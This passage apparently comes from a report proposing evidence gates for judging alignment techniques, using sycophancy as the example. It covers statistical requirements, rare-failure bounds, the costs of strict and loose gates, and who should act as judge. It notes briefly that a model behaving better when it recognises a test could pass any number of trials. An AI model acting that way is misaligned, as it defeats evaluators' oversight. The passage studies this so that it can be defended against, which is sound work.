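| Return for rework | Only some runs improve | The effect is large enough, but a loss exceeds its limit | The effect disappears after one identifiable training step |
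| Reject | No run improves, or a second rework fails | The whole interval is below 5 points, or a second rework fails | The effect occurs only when the model recognises a test, or a second rework fails |

At every gate, the held-out test must show at least half of the main effect. If a result is too imprecise to pass or reject, the judge puts the technique on hold until the team runs a larger test.

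The comparator gets extra training on unrelated conversations because any additional training might change how often a model gives in. The recipe needs an untreated comparison even if the developer already has a remedy for flattery, because two treatments that perform equally well may both be effective or both be useless, as the FDA notes about drugs.

Repeating runs matters more than adding conversations. Suppose the cave-in rate varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points. Five runs with the recipe and five without then give a 95 per cent interval of about 4.4 points either way, however many conversations each model has. The measured fall therefore has to be at least about 9.4 points to pass gate 2. With only two runs of each kind, the interval would be about 13 points either way.

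Frontier runs cost too much to repeat enough times for a precise interval, so gate 3 relies partly on how the runs' results rank. If the recipe had no effect, all three treated runs would beat all three untreated runs by chance one time in 20. Even six runs are realistic only for a technique that developers apply late in training. For a technique applied in pretraining, a developer would probably have to accept weaker evidence at gate 3 and say so.

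The limits on capability loss require large tests. A technique passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is within the limit, so an inconclusive result is not a pass. If the models answer about 70 per cent of questions correctly and the technique does no harm, each model needs about 4,900 questions to have a 90 per cent chance of passing a 3-point limit. A 2-point limit needs about 11,000. Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers, often by a lot.

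Each rework gives a useless technique another chance to pass by luck, so the document allows only two, and each new attempt should use new questions.

### Failures too rare to see

The worst forms of sycophancy are rare. A model might, for example, tell someone they are right to stop taking a medicine they need. A gate could require the rate of such responses to be below one in 10,000 relevant conversations, but a test may well find no cases at all.

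If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, using a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. Lowering this bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

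This test is hard to pass even for a good model. If the model's true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 285,000.

The calculation fails when the trials are not independent. Suppose a team makes 30,000 prompts by writing 300 variations on each of 100 stories. If a model responds the same way to every variation of a story, the team has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3 per cent. If the correlation between variations is only 0.1, the usual correction leaves about 970 effective trials and a bound of about 0.3 per cent, which is still 30 times the target.

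The prompts also have to resemble the conversations the claim is about, and the grader has to detect the failures. A grader that catches 60 per cent of them raises the bound to 5/*n*, so the team would need 50,000 trials. A model that behaves better when it recognises the test can pass any number of trials.

Each training run that uses a technique is also a trial of it. If five runs all produce good models, up to 45 per cent of future runs could still produce bad ones, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would take 29 good runs in a row, which is affordable for small models but hardly for frontier models.

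### What strict and loose gates cost

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate techniques work, and that a test passes 80 per cent of those and 2.5 per cent of the rest. About 80 working techniques and 22 useless ones then get through. Requiring a second, independent test of the same quality cuts the useless ones to fewer than one, but it also rejects about 16 of the working ones, leaving 64.

How strict a gate should be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A useless technique that passes an early gate wastes money, but the next test will probably catch it. If it passes the last gate, it can give developers false confidence in a released model. Early gates should therefore be fairly loose and late ones strict. The FDA similarly accepts more uncertainty about drugs for severe diseases with no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug also harms patients. Modest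 evidence could reasonably be enough to start using a cheap, reversible remedy for everyday flattery, but not a technique that developers rely on as a reason to release a dangerous model.

In AI, delay can also make the evidence out of date. If a gate takes longer than the interval between model generations, the evidence will be about a model that few people still use.

Publishing the criteria helps outsiders hold a team to them, but it also lets the team optimise for them. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn of this with medical benchmarks, whose questions can also enter the training data by accident. Drug companies can't train patients to respond to a drug, but they can make a trial easier, and Prasad and Makary mention trials that compared new drugs with treatments no longer in use. An alignment team could likewise compare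 its technique with an outdated one.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the claim, the endpoint, the comparator and the pass mark, but keep the questions secret until the test is over and then replace them. A team could still train on similar questions of its own, so the illustrative document includes an audit that outsiders write after the recipe is final.

### Who should judge

Developers are good judges at the first gate, where a mistake does little harm, because they know the technique best, have full access to the model and can decide within days. But they also want the technique to pass, and at a late gate they may be under pressure to release a model. In the scheme by Lavin and colleagues, the panels broaden with each level but can still consist entirely of people who benefit from the product.

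Peers from another team or laboratory understand the methods and have less at stake, so they are well placed to notice a weak comparator or a test that wasn't really held out. But they often share the field's assumptions, and researchers at a rival company may have reasons to be harsh or may not get access to the model.

Independent judges have the least to gain from passing a technique. Browne and Bailey's framework includes independent audits or peer review, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call for independent validation even though most of them work for a developer. But independent judges can have difficulty getting access to the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, relied on the company's own account of it. A judge who depends on the developer for data or future work is only partly independent.

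Independent graders can be unreliable too. In medical evaluations, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30 to 40 per cent or more. If two graders disagree on 30 per cent of conversations because each makes random errors at the same rate, a true 10-point fall in the cave-in rate would look like a fall of about 6 points, and a technique that deserved to pass gate 2 could easily fail. AI graders are more consistent, but they tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Either kind of grader should first score a set of conversations whose correct grades are known.

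The work at the last gate could be divided as it is in drug regulation. A drug company designs and runs the trial, but it discusses the plan with the FDA beforehand, and the FDA decides what the results establish. An AI developer could train the models and pay for the computing, while an outside panel approved the criteria, held the secret questions and decided whether the technique passed. The panel would need a contractual right to see every run and to publish its decision without the developer's consent.
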